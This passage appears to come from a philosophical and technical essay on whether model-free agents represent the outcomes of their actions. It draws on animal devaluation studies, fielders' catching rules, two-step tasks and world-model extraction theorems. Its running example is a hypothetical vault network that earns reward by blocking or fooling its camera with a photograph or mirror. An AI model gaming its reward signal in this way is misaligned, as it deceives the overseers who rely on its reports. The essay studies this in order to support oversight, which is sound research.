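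This test is easier to apply to networks than a test of consciousness is. Suppose the vault has learned ten ways to block its camera, and the owners move the camera to another wall and retrain the network on one of the ten. If the other nine also improve, all ten probably share a part of the mechanism that carries information about where the lens is. If each has to be relearned separately, the vault probably has ten separate habits. Improvement in all ten would be evidence of tacit information even if no state of the network had the content "the lens is on the north wall".

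Ruth Millikan proposed a way to assign content to states that have only one use. In her view, the simplest representations describe and direct at once. She named them after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that they should come and eat. A chick does not have to combine a fact with a desire before it runs over. Millikan determined what such a signal represents by asking what the process that uses it was selected to do, and what must be true for that process to succeed in the normal way.

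By that test, a state that triggers the panel might mean both "there is a stranger at the door" and "cover the lens". The second part concerns a result, but it is an instruction rather than a prediction. A reporter that translated this state faithfully could tell the owners what the vault was about to do, and perhaps what the action was for, but not what else would happen because of it.

### The Watt governor

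The engineer James Watt used a mechanism to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that this mechanism regulates the engine without representing anything, and that much of cognition might work similarly. He contrasted the mechanism with an imaginary computer that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed and calculate a new valve setting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a related argument in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He built robots out of layers that linked sensing directly to action, such as one layer for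 avoiding obstacles and another for wandering. He held that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. Chemero and Eck place both men in a wave of anti-representationalism that moved the debate from what representations mean to what makes something a representation.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the engine. In his account, a state stands for something if another part of the system uses it because it carries information about that thing. He went through van Gelder's arguments in turn:

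- Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answered that they don't need the word. Watt added the arms because the flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so the valve needed that information in a form it could use.
- Van Gelder argued that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the valve also uses the angle.
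- Van Gelder then denied that there is a true correlation, since the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Bechtel replied that a representation can be late, or partly wrong.
- The argument that van Gelder considered deepest was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, which is too subtle a relationship for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not stand for something that it also helps to change.

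Bechtel has the stronger argument, given how little his definition requires. The angle of the arms is a clear case of a closed state. Its only use is to move the valve, so it would fail the tests that Cummins and Stich set for belief.

However, the angle of the arms stands for the engine's current speed. The governor works only because closing the valve slows the engine. Watt knew this when he built it, but no part of the governor represents it. If a mechanic fitted the linkage backwards, the arms would open the valve as the engine sped up and drive it faster still, yet their angle would track the speed just as well. Evans's test doesn't find tacit information about the valve's effect either, because the governor has only one response, and the test needs a group of responses that could share a cause.

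### How to catch a ball without knowing where it will land

A fielder running to catch a ball seems to need a forecast much more than a steam engine does. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at 15 metres per second horizontally and 20 upward. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball stays in the air for 4 seconds and lands 60 metres away. A fielder could in theory estimate these speeds, calculate the landing point and run there.

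She can also do without the calculation by attending to the angle at which she looks up at the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her. For fielders who stand still at three distances from the bat, it changes like this:

| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | How the tangent rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m, where the ball lands | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | steadily |
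| 70 m, too far back | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | more and more slowly |
| 50 m, too far forward | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | faster and faster |

The steady rise at 60 metres is exact. After t seconds the ball is 20t − 5t² metres high, which equals 5t(4 − t), and it is 60 − 15t metres away from the fielder, which equals 15(4 − t). Dividing one by the other gives

tan α = t/3.

Seville Chapman pointed out this relationship in 1968. It suggests that a fielder should run so that the tangent keeps rising at a constant rate. If the rise slows down, the ball will fall short, and she should run forward faster. If it speeds up, the ball will go over her head, and she should back away. A fielder who starts at 70 metres and runs forward at 2.5 metres per second sees tangents of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.86, which rise evenly, and she reaches the 60-metre mark just as the ball does.

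She doesn't have to find that particular speed. If she stands still for the first second and then keeps the tangent rising at whatever rate it has reached, she will cover about 2.2 metres in the next second, 3.7 in the one after and 4.1 in the last, and still arrive when the ball does. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, explain why any constant rate of rise works. The ball's height falls to zero as it comes down, so if the tangent is still positive at that moment, the distance between fielder and ball must also have fallen to zero. This is true whatever the shape of the flight, so the rule also works for real balls, which air resistance can slow considerably.

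### What real catchers do

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers as they ran forward or backward for balls from a bowling machine about 45 metres away. The catchers waited for about half a second, accelerated until the tangent of their angle of gaze to the ball was rising steadily, and then adjusted their speed to keep it that way. The rate of rise changed reliably in only 3 of the 42 catches sampled. The catchers were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When the machine fired the ball higher, so that it took about a second longer to reach a similar spot, they ran more slowly instead of getting there early and waiting. Arriving at the last moment would be a needless risk for someone who knew where the ball would land. But McLeod and Dienes acknowledged that they had not tested that knowledge directly, and that catchers might have it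 without using it.

In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (1995), McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser doubted that people can judge acceleration well enough to follow the tangent rule. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line against the background, because people are very good at seeing whether a line curves. In 28 catches by two students who had to run partly sideways, 71% of the running paths curved as this rule predicts, and only 3% were run at a constant speed. The changes in speed count against Chapman's original version of the tangent rule, but not against McLeod and Dienes's version, under which speed usually varies. The curved paths occurred in sideways running, which McLeod and Dienes left out of their experiments.

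Both rules have the fielder correct an error as it appears, without computing a landing point, so it hardly matters which is right for the question of what a fielder represents. A study at Brown University (2010) by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested them against the theory that outfielders use an unconscious model of the ball's flight to compute a landing point. Twelve varsity baseball and softball players chased virtual balls in head-mounted displays, which let the experimenters alter a ball's vertical motion in mid-air. The players' movements fitted the tangent rule, but not the straight-line rule or the computed landing point.

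Following such a rule can have results that the rule does not track. The Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) presented McBeath and colleagues' work as an explanation of why fielders keep running into walls. A rule that concerns only the ball guides the fielder toward the catch whether or not a wall is in the way.

The closest parallel to an agent without a predictor is a network for catching balls that Peter McLeod and a colleague built in 2003. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) describes how the network took the changing angle of gaze as input and produced acceleration forward or backward as output. The researchers started with a range of networks, kept the ones that got closest to the ball, and mixed their structures to make the next generation. After about 50 generations, the networks ran so that the angle rose as it does for human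 catchers. Selection for catching was therefore enough to produce the skill without any training in forecasting. But the researchers gave the networks only the angle, so the result does not show that an agent with a full view of the field would also do without a forecast.

### What catchers cannot report

Professional outfielders have trouble explaining how they catch fly balls. When a writer for Discover's *Catcher of the Fly* asked several of them, one answered, "Beats me." In a more careful study, Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they decide which way to run. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics student trying to derive the answer on the spot. Some of the others credited experience, and the rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, which someone facing an oncoming ball cannot identify.

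In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls on five different paths. The students did well on balls that fell short or flew overhead. For a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters most for catching, their answers scored 28% for accuracy. Most thought their gaze would rise and then fall with the ball, but it rises until the catch. They were about as confident in this answer as in their correct ones.

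The third experiment made the question as easy as possible. Nine people caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, then chose a description of how it had moved from a list of seven. Film of the catch each person made closest to eye level showed the angle of their gaze rising throughout, but more and more slowly. Only one person chose that description for this catch. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end. The rise does become slight towards the end of a catch, which makes "level" an understandable mistake but doesn't explain why two people reported a drop.

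By Stich's tests, the information that steers a catcher is subdoxastic, since most people can neither report it nor use it to correct a false theory. Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from this false theory, in which people imagine the flight from the side and assume that their eyes follow the ball up and down. The theory happens to give the right answer for a ball that falls short. ELK's human simulator presents the same difficulty, because it also answers the easy cases correctly without reading anything from the mechanism that controls the action.

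Reed and colleagues credit catchers with knowledge of the rule for running, which they suppose is encoded in the strengths of connections between neurons. Cummins would say that catchers execute the rule without representing it. Both accounts describe the same mechanism, and in both the catcher has nothing to consult when asked about the rule.

### Where the landing point is

People do make forecasts in similar tasks. Michael Land and Peter McLeod found in 2000 that cricket batsmen look ahead to where the ball will bounce. A year later, Joseph McIntyre and colleagues reported that astronauts in orbit catching a ball launched from above started to respond too early, as though they expected gravity to speed it up. A rule that followed only the ball's visible motion would not have produced that error. McLeod, Reed and Dienes note that fielders use one strategy to get within reach of the ball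 and another to bring their hands to it, and the theory these researchers propose covers only the running.

The evidence about running is more mixed. Some spectators have claimed to see fielders reach the right spot early and wait there. Reed and colleagues answer that the tangent rule allows for this when a fielder is at the right depth and has to move only sideways. In 2016, Boris Belousov and colleagues gave a stronger reason for caution. They modelled a catcher that predicts the ball's flight and plans the best run under uncertainty. Its movements matched the simple rules when it had time to keep watching the ball, but otherwise it ran towards a predicted landing point. The steadily rising tangent that the rule would produce can therefore also come from a forecast.

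Even a fielder who uses only the rule has some information about the future. If the tangent's rise is slowing, the ball will land in front of her unless she speeds up, and she does speed up. It is hard to settle whether her state represents the future fall of the ball or only the present motion of its image. Bechtel discusses a similar choice about cells in a frog's eye that respond to small moving shapes. Researchers call them bug detectors because the frog's reaction is appropriate to bugs. By the same reasoning, the fielder's state could mean that the ball is going to drop short.

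The fielder could not work out from the rule alone where the ball will land. Two seconds into the flight, the fielder who started at 70 metres is at 65 metres and running forward at 2.5 metres per second. An observer who also knew the ball's height and speed could work out that the two will meet at 60 metres. An observer who could examine only the fielder could not tell whether she will run for one more second or for two. The landing point, like the address in Cummins's directions, can be worked out from the fielder and the world together, but perhaps not from the fielder alone. If a gust of wind now carries the ball 3 metres further, a fielder with a forecast has a false belief until she corrects it, whereas a fielder with only the rule changes her speed without ever having had a belief about the landing point.

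## Tests that tell habits from actions guided by expected outcomes

Much as with the fielder, it is unclear whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food to follow. The food that followed earlier presses may instead have strengthened the response, as reward strengthens the vault's command to swing the panel, in which case the rat could press without expecting anything. Rats can't answer questions, so psychologists worked out how to decide between these explanations from behaviour alone, which makes their methods attractive for testing a trained network.

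### Beliefs, desires and spoiled food

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by what it believes and wants:

- **Belief criterion:** the action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain result.
- **Desire criterion:** the action must depend on a desire for that result.

Walking towards food seems to meet both, but an experiment that Wayne Hershberger reported in 1986 shows that this can be misleading. He gave chicks a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. A chick that walked towards the bowl drove it away, while the bowl would soon have caught up with a chick that walked away. The chicks mostly went on chasing the food. If they had been approaching it because they believed that this would get them the food, their failures should have led them to stop.

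Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what an action causes, for instance by delivering food just as often when the rat leaves the lever alone. They can test for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the result, which they call outcome devaluation. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, treats both methods as ways of separating goal-directed behaviour from habit. A devaluation experiment has three steps:

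1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the food and the experimenter then makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike the food.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

The lever must deliver no food in the last step. If pressing still delivered the spoiled food, even a rat acting from habit would soon stop, because something unpleasant would follow each press. When no food arrives, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food and that this food is now disgusting.

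The same reasoning applies to artificial agents. A model-based agent works out the value of pressing from the outcomes it expects:

q(press) = Σ p(o | press) · u(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, and u(o) is how much the agent currently wants outcome o. Suppose half of all presses deliver a pellet worth 1 and the rest deliver nothing, so that pressing is worth 0.5. If illness lowers the pellet's worth to −1, the value of pressing falls to −0.5 before the agent presses the lever again. A model-free agent that learned the value from experience has stored only the number 0.5, not the fact that it came from pellets, so it can correct the number only by pressing again and experiencing the result.

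Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported that rats could pass this test. Their rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another for free. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In the test, rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. The comparison matters because illness alone might make a rat press less, whatever it expected from the lever. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

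Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version of the test that controls for general loss of appetite within a single animal. A rat learns to press two levers, each for pellets of a different flavour, and the experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing. An animal guided by the outcomes it expects should now prefer the lever for the other flavour, whereas an animal that relies on past reward should treat both levers alike.

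### How long habits take to form

Adams reported in 1982 that practice could remove the effect. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before, even though they no longer wanted to eat it. Their behavior looks like the automatic response that Ryle attributed to drill, and the finding became the standard evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

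Later results made the role of repetition less clear. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats could stay sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, in experiments where different actions earned different outcomes. The evidence that repetition forms habits is weaker still in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised for three days kept responding for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had practised for one day cut back. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, in which longer training did not make people more habitual. The end-to-end vault's many thousands of rewarded trials are therefore not enough to show that its response is a habit.

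Even when overtraining makes a rat insensitive to devaluation, the rat may still have the information it has stopped using. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross reported in 2003 that they reversed this effect by temporarily inactivating the infralimbic cortex, a region in the front of the rat's brain. Overtrained rats then pressed less for a devalued food, which they could hardly have done if training had erased what they knew about the lever. A failed devaluation test therefore shows only that an expectation of the outcome isn't controlling the action, and the animal may still have that expectation.

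### The two-step task

An experimenter can spoil a given food for a rat only once, so a devaluation test yields few measurements. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a task in which the value of the outcomes keeps changing. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials for money. On every trial they first chose between two symbols, which led to one of two screens, here called pink and blue. One symbol led to pink 70% of the time and to blue otherwise, and the other did the reverse. Each screen then offered two options, whose chances of paying drifted slowly between 25% and 75%.

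The revealing trials are the ones on which a symbol leads to its less usual screen. Suppose both screens seem to be worth 0.5. A player picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, lands on blue instead, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the symbol it chose, and so becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the blue screen, say to 0.6, and then works out what each symbol is worth:

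- usually pink: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- usually blue: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It should therefore switch to the symbol that it did not choose. A loss after a rare transition has the opposite effect, which gives each kind of learner its own pattern:

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual screen, win | repeat | switch |
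| Usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | switch | repeat |

People's choices showed a mixture of both strategies. They tended to repeat a choice that had been rewarded, but how much a win encouraged them to do so depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a combination of the strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. They found no significant shift towards habit during the session. However, the experimenters had helped the players plan by telling them beforehand that each symbol led mainly to one screen and that this would not change.

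### A model-based pattern from model-free training

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave a simplified version of the task to a recurrent network, whose activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next. They trained it by a model-free method on many episodes in which they changed which screen gave more reward. When they froze its weights and tested it, its choices followed the model-based pattern.

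The network could adapt with frozen weights because its inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. Its activity could carry a record of recent events from trial to trial, and training had shaped that activity into a second learning procedure, much faster than the one that adjusted the weights. This seems to be the evidence needed to defend the stronger reading of footnote 65, because a training method that included no forecasting had produced an agent that appeared to consult a forecast.

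Akam and colleagues had already shown that such an appearance can mislead. They simulated a task in which each action leads to its usual state 80% of the time. One state pays on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two swap every 50 trials. Action A usually leads to state a, and action B to state b. An agent can do well in this task with four fixed responses:

- after a win in a, choose A
- after a win in b, choose B
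- after no win in a, choose B
- after no win in b, choose A

Akam and colleagues call this strategy "reward-as-cue", because the agent treats the place where it last won or lost as a signal for what to do next. It can learn the four responses by ordinary model-free reinforcement and never has to revise them. These responses reproduce every model-based entry in the table. If the agent chooses A, lands in b and wins, it follows the second response and chooses B, as a planner would, but without working out where B leads.

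This habit has a weakness that gives it away, because only the last trial affects the next choice. A planner's estimates build up over many trials, so older wins and losses still have some influence. But Akam and colleagues also described a "latent-state" agent that keeps a running estimate of which state is currently the good one and has a fixed response to each possibility. If it starts with no opinion and wins in b, the probability that b is the good state rises to

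0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

and it will probably choose B. Older trials influence this agent too, and its behaviour looks very much like a planner's. It also earned about as much reward as the model-based agent, so a training process that rewards success has no reason to favour the planner. Statistical comparison could tell the two agents apart in simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but experiments on people are usually far shorter.

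Akam and colleagues doubted that such habits explain most of the human results, because people in these studies had only about 200 trials and the experimenters had explained the structure of the task to them. These reasons don't apply to a trained network, which learns the structure only from reward and may have a very large number of trials in which to find a shortcut.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson examined the influence of the last five trials and reported that the pattern excludes one model-free alternative. It doesn't exclude the latent-state strategy, which also uses several past trials. The same group had trained a similar network two years earlier, and in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) they wrote that they suspected it used a model-free mechanism with a suitable representation of the task's state.

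Later analyses support that suspicion. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on the task and found that a latent-state model predicted their trial-by-trial choice probabilities, while a model-based one did not. The match became closer as the networks received more training. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, measured how far each outcome shifted such a network's preference between the two actions, given its existing preference. The shifts resembled those of an agent using Bayesian inference to track which state is good, rather than those of a model-based agent, with small deviations from the Bayesian pattern that depended on earlier trials.

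A latent-state agent still represents which state is currently rewarded, and its response to each possibility suits the way actions lead to states. But it doesn't need to represent that action B usually leads to state b. If the transitions suddenly reversed, it would keep choosing B whenever b was the good state, and would usually end up in a. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that exploits this weakness by occasionally swapping the common and rare transitions, which breaks the long-run link between where a reward appeared and which action is right. A planner can adjust by learning the new transitions, but a fixed response to the reward's location stops working.

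More varied training might also leave less room for shortcuts. *Learning to reinforcement learn* cites 2007 work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, which calculates the best route from a map of which places lead to which. The two-step task is so small that a few responses can cover it. Results on that task show that model-free training can produce a convincing imitation of planning, but they are far from showing that it never produces real planning.

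Researchers have also given the two-step task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented it to OpenAI's GPT-3 as a series of text prompts and concluded that the model relied on a deliberate model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) used runs of 20 rounds to score language models for "model-basedness". The difficulty Akam and colleagues raised applies to both studies, since a language model could also choose based on where the last reward appeared, without evaluating where each choice leads.

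*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that solving the two-step task requires evaluating the first choice with an internal representation of the transitions. The latent-state agent is a counterexample, at least if "solving" means earning as much reward as a planner. Devaluation would be a more direct test of an agent built on a language model, because a user can change an outcome's value by describing the change in words. The agent could learn which of two tools produces which kind of file, then read that one kind is no longer wanted, and then choose a tool without seeing further results.

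### Spoiling a picture in the vault

The end-to-end SmartVault has no such channel. To see what difference this makes, suppose training has given the network two ways to earn its reward when a stranger comes in. It can swing the panel, whose photograph shows the diamond on a pedestal, or turn the mirror towards the replica, which sits on a blue cushion. Both pictures earn 1, and the network uses each method about half the time. Its owners could then run a devaluation test like the one with two levers:

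1. They block the commands to the panel and the mirror, so that the network can't use either.
2. They put each picture in front of the camera themselves, and give a reward of 1 for the pedestal and −1 for the cushion.
3. They unblock both commands, send in a stranger, and record the network's first command without giving any reward.

Only the first command should count, because once the cushion appears on camera, the network might react to the sight of it, much as a rat might react to the taste of a spoiled pellet. A preference for the panel before either picture has appeared would be evidence that the network connects the mirror with the cushion.

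If the owners have frozen the network's weights, however, the network will fail the test. Reward affects it only by changing its weights, so in the second step it would see the cushion but get no sign that the cushion had become bad. Even a network containing a perfect forecast of the footage would fail in the same way, so the failure would be evidence of how the network is connected to its owners, not of what it knows.

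Rats can fail for a similar reason. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats made ill once after eating sugar did not press a lever less for it until they had tasted it again. Their knowledge of the lever presumably hadn't changed in the meantime. They had to eat the sugar again to find out that they no longer liked it. *Learning to reinforcement learn* reports a parallel in an artificial network. When the researchers withheld reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance even on the easiest task of choosing between two options with different odds of reward.

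If the owners let the network keep training during the second step, REINFORCE would directly change the probability of only the commands the network sends, which cannot include those for the panel or the mirror while both are blocked. The command to turn the mirror could become less likely only as a side effect of changes to weights that contribute to many commands. If it did become less likely while the panel command's probability stayed the same, that would be some evidence of a shared mechanism linking the mirror to the cushion, of the sort that Evans looked for in speakers of a language. If nothing changed, the reason might be that the training rule had no way to adjust the command in response to the picture.

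Another remedy is to build the vault like Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network, with past rewards among its inputs, and train it in a building where the value of each picture changes from night to night. After that training, the vault could respond to the owners' demonstration even with frozen weights. But it could also learn a habit such as "after the cushion earns nothing, swing the panel", and pass the test without any expectation about what the panel or the mirror does.

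To rule this out, the owners could swap the wires to the two motors, so that the panel command turns the mirror and the mirror command swings the panel. Before spoiling the cushion, they would let the network observe the result of each command once, without reward. A network with only the habit would send the panel command and bring up the cushion. A network that used what it had just observed would send the mirror command, although that command had always produced the cushion before. It would have combined a new fact about its actions with a new fact about what its owners want, which is close to what Stich required of a belief. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because a network trained with fixed wiring has had no chance to learn to detect a change in it.

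Even a clear pass would show only that the network has an expectation about the picture, not about the real diamond. To test for an expectation about the diamond, the owners would need two commands that produce the same footage but different results in the room. Both might show the camera the photograph, but only one would also drop a steel cage over the pedestal behind it. The owners would then change which result they wanted and see whether the network's choice changed too. A network with no input for their wishes could not respond to that change, however much it knew about the cage, so the test requires a policy that takes its goal as an input.

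## Recovering a model of the world from a policy's choices

If a policy takes its goal as an input, experimenters can give it thousands of goals and record what it chooses for each. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the policy is competent at enough of these goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment works. The proof does not depend on how engineers built or trained the agent, so it covers agents with no explicit predictor. It is a strong argument that model-free agents do know what their actions lead to, which is the stronger reading of footnote 65. But the theorem makes demanding assumptions, and the agent may not know the model that an observer can recover from its choices.

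### Environment, goals and competence

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other. A world model here is an estimate of every P(s′ | s, a) with a limit on its error.

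The simplest goal is to reach some state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth, n, is the number of goals in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

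For every goal of depth n or less, a competent agent with failure rate δ must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible policy would. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about its beliefs or desires, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

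### Ten swings of a panel

Suppose the owners retrain the end-to-end SmartVault to accept goals, and a worn motor makes its panel jam on 30% of swings. The owners don't know this figure. They give the network a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- light the red lamp, then swing the panel ten times with at most k jams
- light the blue lamp, then swing the panel ten times with more than k jams

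The lamps only show which way the network has picked. After lighting one, the network can't improve its chances, because it has to keep resetting the panel and swinging it whatever happens. It should therefore pick whichever number of jams is more likely, which depends on k:

| k | Chance of at most k jams | Chance of more than k jams | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | blue |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
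| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

An optimal network switches from blue to red at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten swings gives an estimate of 0.3. This matches the jam rate exactly only by luck, because the network would switch at 3 for any rate between about 0.26 and 0.36. More swings would narrow that range. The owners need only the network's choice of lamp for each k, so they don't have to look inside it or even let it swing the panel. They could recover all the transition probabilities by making similar offers about every state, action and outcome.

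A network that isn't optimal may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate δ limits how far off the switch can be. With δ = 0.2 it still has to switch at 3, because choosing the wrong lamp at k = 2 or k = 3 would cut its chance of success by more than a fifth. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 covers any agent with a failure rate of δ on goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

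|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each swing of the panel adds two steps to the goal, one for getting into position and swinging, and one for the outcome. The lamp adds a single step to the total, so a goal with ten swings has depth 21. For an optimal agent, the theorem's upper limit on the error is then √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 0.145. With a hundred swings, the limit falls to about 0.046.

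An agent that fails often can still reveal a good model. If δ is 0.9, the limit is about three times as wide as for an optimal agent, and using goals roughly ten times as deep cancels that increase. The agent also doesn't have to be competent at every goal, because the proof uses only a small set of either-or offers like those about the lamps.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. On their argument, an agent that can handle many long goals has had to learn how the world works, even if its designers hoped, as Brooks did, that it could use the world itself instead of a model. They also suggest that overseers could improve safety by extracting a world model from an agent that knows more than the overseers do, a situation for which the paper cites Christiano and colleagues' work on ELK. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent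 became more capable.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then used a simplified version of the algorithm to estimate every transition probability from the agents' choices.

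For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. For the least experienced, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Using longer goals could not reveal knowledge that the agents had never acquired. Richens and colleagues also measured the deepest goals each agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 4%. The error fell roughly as that depth to the power −1/2, which matches the theorem's limit.

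Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The extraction worked anyway, which suggests that a low average failure rate is enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate.

However, each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, while the extraction algorithm was given only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but not that training without a predictor produces agents competent enough for the theorem to apply.

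*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to the case of an agent without a predictor. It gives conditions under which an observer can recover an environment's dynamics from the q-values of a goal-conditioned, model-free agent, and evidence that the recovered model's accuracy is related to the agent's performance. The method requires q-values, so it would not work on a bare policy trained by REINFORCE.

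### Immediate goals and single goals

The theorem is uninformative when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues showed that a better proof would not change this. They proved in Theorem 2 that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it can achieve or miss at the next step, its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

Suppose the owners ask for a jam at the next step and the network swings the panel instead of turning the mirror. They learn that the panel is at least as likely to jam as the mirror, but not how likely either is. The same choice would be optimal in a building where every command has the same effects, whether the chance of a jam there was 0, 1 or anything in between. The owners learn more from the lamp offers because these make the network compare the jam rate with a number the owners control.

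The original end-to-end SmartVault has only one goal, so its owners can't make it any offers, and Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Its policy still carries some information about its surroundings, because it would work well in some buildings and badly in others. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward function contains N log m bits of information about an environment with N states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, which is enough to record one of five actions for each state. A full model would need a set of probabilities for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. The list of best actions rules out many environments, but many others remain that differ in what those actions lead to.

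Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem is famous for the claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states more exactly that, among the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy that preserves its structure.

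Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a regulator must have a deterministic policy. The "model" in the theorem is the policy itself, which assigns an action to each state and may assign the same action to every state. A vault that kept the photograph in front of its lens all night, whatever happened, would make the footage perfectly predictable. It would count as a good regulator of the footage, and therefore as a model, even though it didn't respond to anything in the building.

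*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to agents that sense only part of their environment. In this version, an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. But the interpretation is the observer's, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the vault that always covers its lens.

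### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions behind Theorem 1. Many trained policies randomise. A policy that tossed a coin to choose between the lamps would succeed half the time for every k, so its failure rate on the lamp offers would never exceed 1/2, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes proved that any failure rate below 1/2 is enough for recovery, although the error bound is looser than for a deterministic agent.

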